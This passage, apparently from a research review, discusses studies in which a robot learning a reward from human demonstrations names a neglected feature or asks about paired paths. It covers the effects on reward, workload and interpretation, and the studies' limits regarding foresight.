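Naming the feature led to significantly better rewards than either alternative, though the improvement was only about 2 percent of the scale. When people weren't told the feature's name, the extra demonstrations made the robot slightly worse.

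After watching the robot, people missed the neglected feature entirely in 9 of 24 tasks, compared with 4 when they had no guidance. The instructions probably contributed, because they told people who had watched the robot to focus on "just what it seems the robot doesn't understand", so those who guessed wrong concentrated on the wrong thing. People without guidance mostly tried to do everything well. Any method that relies on people to diagnose a fault from a video may have the same problem, since these participants knew all four objectives and still often guessed wrong.

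Watching a robot can be more useful when its mistakes are easier to interpret. In *Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods* (Gu, Croft and Kulić, 2024), 26 people taught a simulated robot to reach goals on a grid. After every five demonstrations, some participants saw five examples of what it had learned, with a representative mix of successes and failures. Everyone who saw examples eventually taught the robot to reach a goal from every square, but four people who saw none never did. Those who saw examples also needed fewer demonstrations and predicted the robot's behaviour more accurately. One of them realised that "it's not going to learn from one side".

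On the grid, a failure showed directly where the robot needed more teaching. But a single path across Merker and colleagues' table could be too close to the laptop, too close to a person and too high at once, and people had to guess which of these the robot was asking about. Gu and colleagues also counted a path as successful if it ended at a goal the participant had demonstrated, so a robot that soiled a rug on the way would have passed.

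Merker and colleagues expected naming the feature to reduce workload, but found no significant difference. On a scale from 0 to 100, average workload was 25.6 when the robot named the feature, 28.1 without guidance, and 28.3 after people watched the robot. People still had to move the same arm the same number of times. Five participants preferred hearing the feature, five preferred watching the robot, and two preferred no guidance. Some who preferred watching said a path was easier to repair when they could see it. A robot could both show its plan and name the doubtful feature, but the study did not test this combination.

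### Where the improvement came from

The explanation improved the score only when the robot used different values of $\beta_i$ for the original and new demonstrations. When the researchers pooled the demonstrations and treated them all equally, the score changed by −0.017, almost the same as without guidance, so the explanation did not produce demonstrations that were better for ordinary learning. When the researchers used these different values of $\beta_i$ with all three ways of teaching, the differences between the three were no longer significant, although naming the feature still did slightly better.

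Merker and colleagues object to having the robot use its diagnosis to weight the demonstrations instead of telling the person, because the weighting is justified only if the robot knows what the person attended to. The objection is convincing for people who had watched the robot, since they often emphasised the wrong features, but weaker for people without guidance, who said they had emphasised the neglected feature in 20 of 24 tasks.

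But those people had just heard a reminder of all four objectives. An owner at home would not get one and would be more likely to neglect the laptop again. The study may therefore underestimate how much naming the feature helps.

The demonstrations did change when the robot named a feature, but Merker and colleagues report that people also became less consistent about the features it had not mentioned. When it asked about distance from a person, for example, average distances from the laptop varied about three times as much between participants. The robot therefore has to give the unmentioned features less weight in the new demonstrations.

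People also interpreted the robot's explanation in different ways. Some took "uncertain about distance to the laptop" as a request to show a safe working distance, so they moved closer to the laptop than they had without the explanation. Others kept the mug as far away as possible. These responses cancelled out, so the average distance was almost the same as without the explanation.

The robot's reward makes this ambiguity worse because it multiplies distance by a weight. If the weight is positive, further is always better. Someone who thinks 30 cm is safe and 60 cm is no safer cannot express that, and their careful demonstration at 30 cm looks like a weak preference for distance. Merker and colleagues suggest adding a picture of the intended behaviour to the question. A person could also teach a feature that stops changing beyond 30 cm, like the laptop feature used to test feature traces.

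### Asking about two paths instead

Another demonstration is more work for a person who has already struggled to show everything at once. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) instead have the robot show two simulated paths, name the neglected feature and ask which path the person prefers.

Before asking, the robot also revises what it learned from the demonstrations. It keeps its estimates for features that received attention, assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero, and completely discards its estimates for neglected features, because careless demonstrations can be misleading as well as uninformative. If someone happened to carry the cup close to people, the robot may have learned that closeness is good, and would need several questions to correct this. The robot then chooses the pair of paths whose comparison it expects to reduce its uncertainty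 most, which will usually be a pair that differs in the neglected feature.

In simulation, discarding the misleading estimates improved the score by an average of 13 percent after five questions, compared with a standard method that kept them. But a false alarm makes the robot discard a correct estimate, and it then performs worse until it has relearned the estimate from the answers.

Twelve people answered ten questions per task under each of four conditions, with or without the changed beliefs and with or without the named feature. Both changes led to significantly better rewards, and the two together worked best. In this study, naming the feature also reduced workload, from about 25 to 17 on a scale from 0 to 100. Answering questions took much less physical effort than moving the arm had in the earlier study (average ratings of 3.8 and 31.7), but the rest of the workload did not clearly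 differ.

Answers that focus on one feature don't show how to balance it against the others. Suppose path A passes 40 cm from a person and 10 cm from a laptop, while path B passes 30 cm from the person and 40 cm from the laptop. Someone might prefer B overall but choose A when the robot asks them to focus on the person. The robot learns that distance from people matters, but not whether an extra 10 cm is worth the risk to the laptop.

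More questions of this kind can even make the reward worse. The robot keeps the sum of its squared weights at or below 1. With two features, raising the weight for people from 0.6 to 0.95 lowers the largest possible weight for the laptop from 0.8 to 0.31. In simulations with one neglected feature, the score rose over the first few questions and then declined. Some participants also noticed the difficulty, and one was not "sure how much to prioritize" the named feature. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the focus as the robot learns, but have not tested when the robot should do this.

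### Attention is not foresight

In the demonstration study, the researchers told participants before they used each teaching method to keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from people and electronics. They gave nearly the same list in the study with pairs of paths. So the named feature was always one that participants already knew they should care about. The studies show that a reminder can make teaching more useful, but they do not test whether a robot can alert people to side effects they have never considered.

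They also don't test the robot's diagnosis on real people. The robot always named the correct feature because the researchers supplied it. Participants didn't cause the original neglect, since everyone started from the same fixed demonstrations. In the study of paired paths, a program generated those demonstrations. Real people may neglect a feature only occasionally, or for part of a movement, and so leave a less obvious pattern than a simulated demonstrator that ignores it throughout.

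Everyone in these studies cared about the feature the robot named. At home, an owner who doesn't care about an old laptop might still avoid it in demonstrations just because the robot asked them to focus on it. The robot would then learn a concern that the owner doesn't have. Merker and colleagues suggest that the robot could first ask whether the feature matters. It would then need to ask for the three demonstrations only if the owner said yes.

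The method could still help with foresight in some cases. If an owner has never thought about the laptop, their demonstrations will probably vary in the same way as those of someone who was busy with the cup. The robot would ask about the laptop in both cases, and its question might lead the owner to consider the danger for the first time. This would work only if the feature were on the robot's list and passed the language model's filter, and if the owner understood why it matters. An owner who doesn't know that a rug's dye runs could hear "I am uncertain about how to handle wet wheels on the rug" and still drive the robot across it.
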